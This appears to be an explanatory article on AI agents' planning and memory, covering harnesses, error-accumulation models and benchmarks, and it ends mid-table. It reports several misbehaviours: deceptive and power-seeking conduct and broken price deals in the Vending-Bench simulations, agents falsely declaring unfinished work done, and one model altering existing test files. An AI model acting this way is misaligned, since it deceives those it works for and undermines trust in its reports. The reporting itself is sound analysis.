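# AI agents with memory and planning: what they can do on open-ended tasks, and how to forecast their adoption

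## What are these agents, and what is an open-ended task?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet program or a code interpreter. A language model on its own takes in text, such as a question, produces text in response and stops. An agent built on the same model can write and run software, search a company's files or post entries in the company's accounting system. How well agents handle long, loosely defined work is a separate question from how soon people will give them that work, though the two are easy to confuse.

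### From a language model to an agent

A model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. Someone gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for example to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model has already seen. The model uses this longer text to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the work as finished or reaches a limit. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

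Other people use the word "agent" more loosely. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use it assume everyone shares their definition. He praised a definition by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic that separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the steps beforehand, such as extracting the total from an invoice, comparing it with the order and filing the result. An agent directs its own process, so it might decide that the invoice is a duplicate and skip extracting the total.

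Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of the field, write one turn of the loop as a product of two probabilities:

P(z, a | h) = P(z | h) × P(a | h, z)

Here h is the history (everything the agent has observed, reasoned and done so far), z is the new reasoning, and a is the action. The model generates z from h, then generates a from h and z together. The action and its result become part of h for the next turn. A mistake on turn three therefore stays in the input on every later turn unless something removes or corrects it.

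The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the tools, manages the text the model receives and stores whatever the agent keeps. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on bookkeeping with a fairly typical harness. It gave each model 91 tools, including email, spreadsheets and accounting software, and allowed at most 500 steps and 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task.

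The evidence on how much the harness matters is mixed. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does. In one example, an engineer at Anthropic asked a Claude model in one sentence for a program to make retro video games. Working alone, the model produced a game that ignored the player's input. In a harness with separate planning, building and testing agents, the same model produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This was a single comparison, judged by the engineer who built the harness. In the accounting tests, a purpose-built harness raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average, and most of the failures that Benchek and colleagues examined in the three best models were failures of reasoning. A better harness probably helps most when the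 model already has the skill a task requires but loses track of what it is doing. Either way, a test score measures the model and harness together.

### The context window, memory and planning

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. In an agent, this includes the instructions, the files and the result of every tool call. A large window holds about a million tokens, but lethain notes in *Building an internal agent* that even one of that size can run out. Models also recall what is in the window less accurately as it fills, even before it runs out. Anthropic attributes this partly to their architecture, which relates every token to every other. This makes n² pairs for n tokens, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs.

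Once the context window is full, the agent must either stop or continue with less text. Usually, the model summarises its own history and continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. A harness can also start a fresh agent with a written handover. Both methods discard detail before anyone knows which details will matter. For example, an agent doing a firm's books might omit from its March summary that one supplier bills a year in advance, then look in June for an invoice that the supplier isn't going to send.

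Persistent memory is information, such as notes, records or saved procedures, that remains available in later sessions. The simplest form is a file that the agent writes and later reads. A large context window does not provide persistent memory. Even a model with room for a million tokens starts the next session blank unless the harness has stored something. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers conflate long context, long horizons and long-term memory. Long context is a property of the model, a long horizon (many steps) of the task, and long-term memory of the whole system. Any of them can occur without the others. For example, a chat assistant that stores a user's preferred tone has long-term memory but may never face a task of more than two steps.

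Planning means choosing subgoals and their order, and revising both as results come in. An agent closing the March accounts might plan to match the ledger against the bank statement, then estimate unbilled expenses, then write the report for the owners. If the statement shows a payment that nobody recorded, the agent should trace it before going on, because the later figures depend on it. In some harnesses, the model that does the work also plans it, while others use a separate agent for planning.

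### What makes a task open-ended

Four properties make a task open-ended. The goal is underspecified, so part of the job is to work out what the person wants. There is no fixed method. Success can't be checked quickly and automatically. Later steps depend on earlier results, so nobody can write out all the steps in advance. Each property is a matter of degree, and a task can have one without the others.

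Verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, are at the other end of the scale. They can still be hard. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a task few people could do. Formalising the proof means rewriting a famously long argument in a language that a computer can check line by line.

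The automatic check matters more than the other properties for predicting where agents improve. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and is adjusted to favor the attempts that score well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can supply the score. Developers find the method harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Research also tends to focus on checkable tasks. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state "together with a checkable completion criterion", which leaves out much of what people do at work.

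Three jobs show the range.

| | Fixing a failing software test | Preparing a company's monthly accounts for a year | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Exact: the test must pass | Clear in outline, with judgment calls inside it | Vague: find something worth doing |
| Method | Familiar routines cover most cases | Set procedures for most entries, none for the odd ones | None |
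| Check | Run the test and see within seconds or minutes | Partial: the books must balance, but balanced books can be wrong | Months or years, and experts may still disagree |
| Dependence on earlier results | Slight | Each month opens with the last month's balances | Heavy: each finding changes what is worth trying next |

A software test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the right answer, but incorrect code can still pass a weak test. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into the training data.

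The accounts fall in the middle, which makes them the more useful example. Every month someone has to match records against bank statements, post invoices, estimate expenses that have not yet been billed, and explain departures from the budget. Accounting software rejects entries that do not balance, but it accepts a balanced entry in the wrong place. For example, it would let an agent book a whole year's insurance premium as a January expense, which overstates January's expenses and understates those of the next eleven months.

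APEX-Accounting covers part of this job. Its 42 accounting experts helped build ten fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month, and wrote 160 tasks with short prompts like those an accountant gets at work. For a typical task, the agent has to find and read seven or eight files, among which the builders planted contradictions. Freezing the books makes the work gradable, but it means that agents never have to deal with their own mistakes from the month before. Over a real year, an agent might do better than these tests suggest if it learned the company's habits, or worse if its errors accumulated.

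*YC-Bench* provides some evidence for the pessimistic reading. In this simulation, an agent runs a business, hiring staff and picking contracts while the payroll grows, some clients act in bad faith, and poor decisions compound. Only three of the 12 models tested consistently ended with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, though newer models have since overtaken it.

Choosing a research direction is open-ended in all four ways. A laboratory may wait years to learn whether it chose well, and it will never see how the options it rejected would have turned out.

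### What competence would require

An agent that could choose a research direction well, and then follow it, would need at least six abilities.

1. It would have to keep the goal. Chen and colleagues describe agents that drift away from their original goal on tasks lasting hours, and a research programme leaves far more time to drift.
2. It would have to divide the work into pieces that it can finish, in an order that lets the early results inform the later ones.
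3. It would have to notice and repair its own errors, including those that produce no error message. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) is a test of building financial spreadsheets. Misread instructions or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the frontier agents' erroneous attempts there, and trouble with building or delivering the spreadsheet only 13%. In one kind of misreading, agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. A spreadsheet with that mistake in it calculates perfectly well.
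4. It would have to learn from earlier rounds, so that an experiment that fails in spring changes what it tries in autumn. In YC-Bench the strongest predictor of success was use of a scratchpad, the only place where information survived once older text had dropped out of the context window. Better models may simply keep better notes, so this is suggestive at most.
5. It would have to judge quality without a grader. The Anthropic engineer found that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Tuning a separate agent to be a sceptical judge proved much easier than making the working agent critical of itself.
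6. It would have to know when to ask. An agent that asks about everything saves nobody any time, and one that never asks can spend a month on the wrong problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, covers turns that end before the work is done as well as caution that builds up, so even current models need some steering here.

We judge evidence about capability by what it shows about each ability on this list. A high score on short coding tasks is some evidence that an agent can divide work and repair errors, weak evidence that it can keep a goal for months, and almost no evidence that it can judge quality where no test exists.

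### Capability, adoption and how benchmarks measure

Capability is what an agent can do. Adoption is the regular use of agents for real work, which doesn't include having access to them, trying them out or announcing plans to use them. A firm might have an agent that reconciles its bank accounts well and still keep a person on the job because it worries about where its data goes. In a Stanford survey of 277 accountants, cited by Benchek and colleagues, accountants raised that worry even though the survey also found that AI had improved the quality of their work. People may also give agents work they do badly, because doing so is cheap and nobody checks the results closely. The adoption lag, which capability tests don't measure, is the time between when an agent can first do a kind of work and when people routinely use it for that work.

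Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, depends heavily on what counts as success. In July 2026 the best model on APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. If a task counts only when the whole answer is right, the best result for any model was 21.5% of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, and 2.6% solved in all eight. A firm that plans to check every answer might care about the 21.5% figure, but one that wants to stop checking needs to know the 2.6% figure.

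The kind of grading can also change which model looks best. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Anthropic's Fable 5.2 the stronger choice for difficult, complex or long tasks, but Opus 5.5, Anthropic's everyday model, still did better on two benchmarks where a judge evaluates the finished product.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Accounting's certification exams were approaching saturation in 2023, when the language model GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four of them. Yet scores on month-end work were low three years later, so a good exam result is weak evidence that a model can do accounting work.

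As of December 2026, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That figure is based on the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent should complete at a given rate, such as half the time. The models' judgment lags behind their ability to finish long tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

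## How do agents plan a long task, and why do they fail?

Most agents plan with some mixture of five methods: alternating thought and action, writing a plan in advance, revising it after failures, delegating parts of the work, and training on long tasks.

### Methods of planning

The simplest method is the basic agent loop, often called ReAct, in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. An agent closing the March accounts can therefore investigate an unexpected payment when it finds one. This fixes the main weakness of a model that answers in one go, which is that it has to guess at facts it could look up. But nothing in the method makes the agent plan beyond its next action, so it can take a hundred sensible steps to trace one payment and never write the report.

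Alternation also depends on the earlier thoughts staying available. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test of this on a set of puzzle games. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move, and it scored 13.3%. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

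An agent can instead write the whole plan first and then execute it. This keeps the goal and the order of work in view, and a person can read the plan before the agent acts. But the agent commits to the plan before it has seen the facts. For example, a plan for March that starts from February's closing balance fails at the first step if that balance is wrong. Planning in advance works best when the method is already known, so it works poorly for open-ended tasks.

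Most harnesses therefore let the agent revise its plan when a step fails, but failures can be hard to notice. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by re-examining it without outside feedback. An agent gets such feedback when a ledger doesn't balance, but not when it makes a plausible, wrong estimate of unbilled expenses. An agent revising its plan can also return to ideas that have already failed. Frieder's agent for the same puzzle games, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), tests its guesses about the rules in short batches of actions and records which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. This record should stop it from retrying rejected guesses, but Frieder credits the agent's high score to many design and training choices together, so it is unclear how much the record contributed.

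A fourth method is for a lead agent to hand parts of the task to subagents, each with its own context window, and assemble the results. Some evidence suggests that a fresh start helps. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small open model chains of simple sums in which each step used the previous answer. The model made more errors on a chain of 48 steps than on one of 24. When Zhao posed the second half as a separate task, the error rate fell back to that of a short chain. But Zhao supplied the correct starting value, whereas a lead agent may pass on a wrong one, which would carry the mistake into the subagent's work. Subagents can also make incompatible decisions, such as treating the same supplier in two different ways, and they cost more to run.

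These four methods change how the harness uses a model. Reinforcement learning on long tasks changes the model itself. It is hard to do, because one score at the end of a twelve-hour attempt gives little information about which of several hundred actions mattered, and the record of the attempt doesn't fit in the context window. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, dealt with both problems while training an open model to reproduce machine-learning papers:

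1. They had the model imitate thousands of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They cut each record into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the text of the paper at the start of every piece.
2. They then applied reinforcement learning in stages, with a longer time limit at each stage. A second model graded the code against a rubric.

On PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, imitating the split records raised the score from 38.6 to 55.9 and lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733. Reinforcement learning added another 6.7 points, bringing KLong's final score to 62.6, still below the 69.8 of the model it copied. Most of the gain therefore came from copying a stronger agent's long runs. The method still needs a grader, and if the grader is poor, the model learns to meet its poor standards. KLong's training used a different grading model from the one in the final test,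 partly to limit this.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. If p is 99%, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten errors, its rate of unrepaired errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

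| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

An agent that catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, the same gain as if it made a tenth as many errors. This is probably a large part of why agents do so well on long tasks that have an automatic check. But this estimate overstates the benefit, because it assumes that repairs take no time or effort and happen before later steps build on the error. If an agent records a full year's insurance premium as a January expense and finds the mistake in June, it has to redo five months of reports.

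### The half-life model

Counting steps is awkward, since one agent's step may be another's ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the time a human would need and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, and T₅₀ is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human one day has a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days.

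In this model, the horizon at any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

The measured gap between 50% and 80% horizons is wider than Ord's model predicts. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that are a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the data are.

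In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. When k is 1, this is the half-life model; when k is below 1, the failure rate falls over time. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. So if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

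Estimates of high-reliability horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, slightly below METR's measured range, and the 99% horizon of the 40-hour agent drops from 35 minutes to about two minutes. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, which is a problem because much useful work needs that level of reliability.

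### When errors are not independent

The 37% figure and the half-life model both depend on the assumption that errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, because a mistaken belief early in a run causes many later mistakes. Clustering can make complete success more likely at the same average error rate. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect. Steps still succeed 99% of the time on average, and 99% of runs succeed completely.

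Clustering also limits how much a second attempt helps. If attempts were independent, an agent that fails half the time would fail twice in a row only a quarter of the time. But Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's repeated runs, which found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Success seems to depend more on whether the agent can do the task than on luck.

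Because of this, Hamilton's fit describes the data but doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail in the next hour as they work. Imagine an agent whose half-life is one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, with equal numbers of each. It fails 28% of one-hour tasks. Its success rate on eleven-hour tasks is only 7% lower, in relative terms, than on ten-hour tasks, because it already fails nearly all the hard tasks at ten hours. The overall failure rate seems to fall with time, though it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length isn't enough to distinguish this from a failure rate that really does fall. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

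There is also some evidence that the same steps get harder when they belong to a longer task. In one of Zhao's experiments, the model got the first 24 sums right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but got the same 24 sums right in only 573 of 800 when the chain went on to 48. A second model did 31 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the chain doubled to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. These were small open models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the result contradicts an assumption behind all the simple models of long tasks, that a long task is only as hard as its steps combined.

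### A test with unstated goals

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of planning without instructions. It consists of 135 handmade, turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes it, the agent is not told the objective or the rules. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

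The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score required a special test setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the setup affects a model's score. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. On the setting with no extra reasoning, it scored 35.2% and 96.7% respectively. Much of the apparent inability to plan seems to have been the loss of plans the model had already made. The standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies,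 but the adapted figure is more relevant for predicting what agents will do in practice, since commercial agents already keep their reasoning in this way.

GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On the adapted harness, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning more efficiently than machines.

The best models have now saturated the test, but cheaper ones have not. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.8% in October. The test measures only some of the abilities that open-ended work requires. Its games are deterministic, and each has a fixed goal that the agent can discover, whereas a person choosing a research direction has no hidden right answer to find. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

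### Running a business

Andon Labs's Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can keep a sensible strategy going for a long time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom act in bad faith. The record of a run is many millions of tokens long, far more than any context window holds. The score is an average over five runs. The designers estimated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000 in the year.

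In a later version, several agents run competing machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, with an average balance of $11,182. That balance isn't comparable with the $63,000, because the agents were taking one another's customers. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

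*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by several Claude models in the simulation, and judges Claude Fable 5 worse than Opus 4.8 in this respect. Scoring in dollars rewards such behaviour, so a high balance is evidence of sustained planning, but not of planning that an owner would approve of.

Real shops have been harder for agents to run than simulated ones. In Project Vend, which IntuitionLabs dates to mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small office shop in San Francisco. Futurism describes a similar trial in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 and another acted as its chief executive. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business went broke. A supervising agent evidently doesn't help much if it shares the weaknesses of the agent below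 it. Both trials used models now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current agents. But they included customers who enjoy talking a machine into bad purchases, a pressure the early simulations lacked.

### Typical failures

One recurring pattern in the records of failed runs is that the agent loses track of its goal. As the history grows, the original instruction becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. An agent that set out to close the accounts might end up tidying the supplier list. Liu, Ma and colleagues put the task description at the start of every training piece partly for this reason, and many harnesses do something similar while the agent works.

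Agents also fail by repeating an approach that has already failed, though simply retrying the same action has become less common. When METR's researchers compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with those of a later model, they found the later one much more likely to adapt after a mistake than to repeat the action. Both still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information.

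A subtler form is holding on to a wrong theory. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays by two models that scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. On the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, the model kept the theory that had seemed to work and never recovered. GPT-5.5 had nearly the opposite problem, so advice to persist would help it but harm Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but then drifted to others, comparing one game in turn to Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and never settled on a plan.

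Agents also stop too early. To prevent this, the KLong team disabled the tool for ending an attempt until the attempt was past its early stages. This keeps the agent working longer but doesn't ensure that the extra work is good.

The most troublesome failure for whoever assigned the task is a false report of success. One characteristic failure of long tasks, according to Chen and colleagues, is declaring a half-finished job done. An agent might report that it has reconciled the March accounts when it has matched only the payments it could find. Other failures tend to be easier to notice. This one also removes the benefit of repair in the arithmetic above, because people don't look for errors in work that seems complete.

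## How do agents remember, and does experience make them better?

An agent that makes a mess of the March accounts can do better in April only if something it learned in March is still there in April. The model normally doesn't change between the two months, so whatever carries over has to sit in the software around it. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe every kind of learning with one update rule:

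(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds to any input. The stored state s is everything the harness keeps, such as notes, records and saved programs. The experience e might be an error message, a bookkeeper's correction or the full record of a failed attempt. The procedure U uses this experience to update the weights, the stored state or both. Continual learning means that repeated updates improve later work and leave earlier abilities intact.

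Most deployed agents change only s. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that a model's weights stay frozen once its developer releases it, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them. Changing s is easy, and a person can open a notes file and delete a wrong line. But the unchanged model has to find the right note, read it and apply it every time, so an agent can have excellent notes and be no better at the job.

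### Ways of storing experience

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term memories with terms from psychology. Episodic memory records what happened, semantic memory holds stable facts, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. Suppose the accounting agent deals with a supplier called Harlow. "Harlow sent a bill for the whole year in January" would be an episodic memory, "Harlow bills annually" would be semantic, and a script that spreads an annual bill over twelve months would be procedural.

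The most common memory mechanism is a summary that the harness makes when the context window fills up. In *No Reset*, a study from Meta, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) cut the window to 32,000 tokens on a set of personal-assistant tasks, which forced frequent summaries. Accuracy fell by 2 to 12 percentage points, even when each task had its own session. But on long runs of coding tasks, all three models were less accurate with a million-token window holding up to 900,000 tokens of raw history than with a 200,000-token window and summaries.

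A notes file lets the agent choose what to keep, but some models rely too much on what they find in it. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay otherwise optimistic about notes, describes an irrelevant "apple note" that Claude ignored but Kimi K2.5 always brought up.

Retrieval by similarity can handle a much longer history. The harness cuts past logs into chunks, and a small model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the agent has a question, the harness converts it the same way and adds the closest chunks to the context. But a chunk can resemble the question without answering it. An agent trying to find out why Harlow's June invoice is missing will retrieve many June invoices, even though the explanation is a payment in January. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that this method often misses the evidence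 in agents' logs, which are full of tables, code and other machine output. Summaries of these logs also lose a lot of information, because most compression methods rely on the redundancy in human conversation, and logs have little of it.

One alternative is to record events and their causes. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues built a memory that stores a run as a graph, with links from each state to the earlier ones it depends on. An agent could follow the links back from the missing invoice to the January payment, or search by keyword. The system correctly answered 57.2% of questions about past runs, more than any existing memory system they tested. But a model has to work out the causes, and a wrong link may do more harm than a missing one because the agent will follow it.

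Keeping the raw logs as ordinary files and having a coding agent search them can also work well. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on histories of up to 500 past runs by web agents, about 115 million tokens in all. The paper's file-searching agent answered 72.5% of questions correctly, against 48.5% for the strongest existing similarity-based system. But this approach is slow. An off-the-shelf coding agent took about three minutes per question, and the paper's specialised version was only about a third faster.

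Agents can also save procedures. In the Meta study, they wrote small scripts and reused them on later tasks without being told to. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. That was enough for the original task, but the script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the limit carried over to later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed retrieval limit and 86.7% with scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, because the scripts weren't assigned at random.

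### Changing the weights

The remaining option is to update the weights, θ. The same weights store what a network has learned from many tasks, so adjusting them for a new task can overwrite what it learned from an old one. Researchers first described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. For example, an accounting model trained only on one firm's unusual conventions might get worse at other firms' books.

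Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, or by leaving the main model alone and training a small set of extra weights on top of it, a method called low-rank adaptation. Transformer reports that this works for small updates but not for large changes of skill. Google's Titans design adds a module that adjusts its own weights while the model runs, and Google's Nested Learning method combines weights that change quickly with others that change slowly. Google demonstrated Nested Learning on a model with at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number leading models are thought to have. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

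In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has co-founded a company whose plans depend on this. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features another startup, Engram, which wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, giving it the kind of company knowledge a long-serving employee has. This would be an exception, since deployed agents' weights usually stay fixed.

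Updating weights has drawbacks even if forgetting is solved. Nobody can correct a mistake in the weights by deleting a line, as they could in a text file. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid.

### Wrong and outdated memories

Errors accumulate within a task, and memory can carry them into later tasks. If an agent wrongly concludes in March that Harlow bills monthly and writes that down, the note will look the same in April as a correct one.

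An agent's notes can also become outdated. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests this by having an agent answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, using as few queries as it can. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere, so an agent that learns this early can answer later questions quickly. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns. Agents often stuck to early, incorrect beliefs, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

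Checking a memory before using it is the obvious defence, but it takes some of the effort the memory was supposed to save. Agents in the Meta study mostly saved the effort instead of checking. On coding tasks, they inspected 24–32% fewer files in continuous sessions than in fresh ones. This caused no problems for two of the three models, but the third, DeepSeek V4 Pro, made broad edits early and then changed existing test files about ten times as often as in fresh sessions.

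### Three things that memory tests measure

The older tests measure recall of past conversations. LoCoMo has questions about long-running chats between people, and LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past sessions with an assistant. A typical question might require the system to find which city the user moved to and notice that a later message changed the answer. Reported averages for the length of LoCoMo's histories range from roughly 9,000 to 16,000 tokens, so a current model can read an entire history at once and hardly needs a memory system.

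A newer group of benchmarks tests memory of an agent's own work. AMA-Bench has 2,496 questions about real runs in six areas, including web browsing, software and games. Some test plain recall, while others require the system to identify what made an action possible or what state things were in afterwards. LongMemEval-V2 covers what a colleague would learn in an unfamiliar workplace, such as how to carry out a common procedure or which button fails without warning. Both still consist of questions about finished runs. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing memory in use, because in several of its tests the agent writes code, browses or talks to a customer while a memory system manages its context. It compares the same model's scores with and without the memory system.

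It is hard to design a memory test that actually requires memory. In an early version of MemGym's research task, frontier models scored between 0.70 and 0.85 without memory, using only what they had learned in training. When the designers replaced the real names, numbers and dates with invented ones, scores without memory fell to nearly zero.

The third thing to measure is improvement, meaning whether the agent does its tenth task better because of the first nine. Recall tests don't measure this, because the question points to the relevant memory and the answer is usually a fact that somebody stated. To improve, an agent has to extract a lesson that nobody stated, recognise unprompted that it applies to a new task, act on it, and drop it when it stops being true. For example, an agent that correctly answers "How often does Harlow bill?" could still fail to use that fact and spend an hour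 in June looking for the invoice.

There is some evidence that a system can be good at one of these abilities without being good at another. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues found that memory systems that beat plain long contexts on conversation tests often did worse than them on agents' logs. In LongMemEval-V2, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the right excerpts and helpful notes, so that it didn't have to search. It correctly answered 95% of questions about fixed features of a website but only 47% of those about recurring pitfalls, which are the closest thing in that test to lessons from experience.

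### Continual Learning Exam

The largest test of agents on linked professional work is *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task is a ladder of five assignments, or levels, in the same job, for a total of 600 levels. To pass a level and unlock the next, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. Files and records from earlier levels stay in place. The agent's weights are frozen, but it keeps its notes and skills as it works through all 120 ladders in a fixed order.

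One ladder puts the agent on a team whose chip uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design. The public version has since gained bug and security fixes.

| Level | Assignment | What it takes from earlier levels | Checklist items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what has changed in the design's interface and which fixes affect the team's chip | Nothing | 25 |
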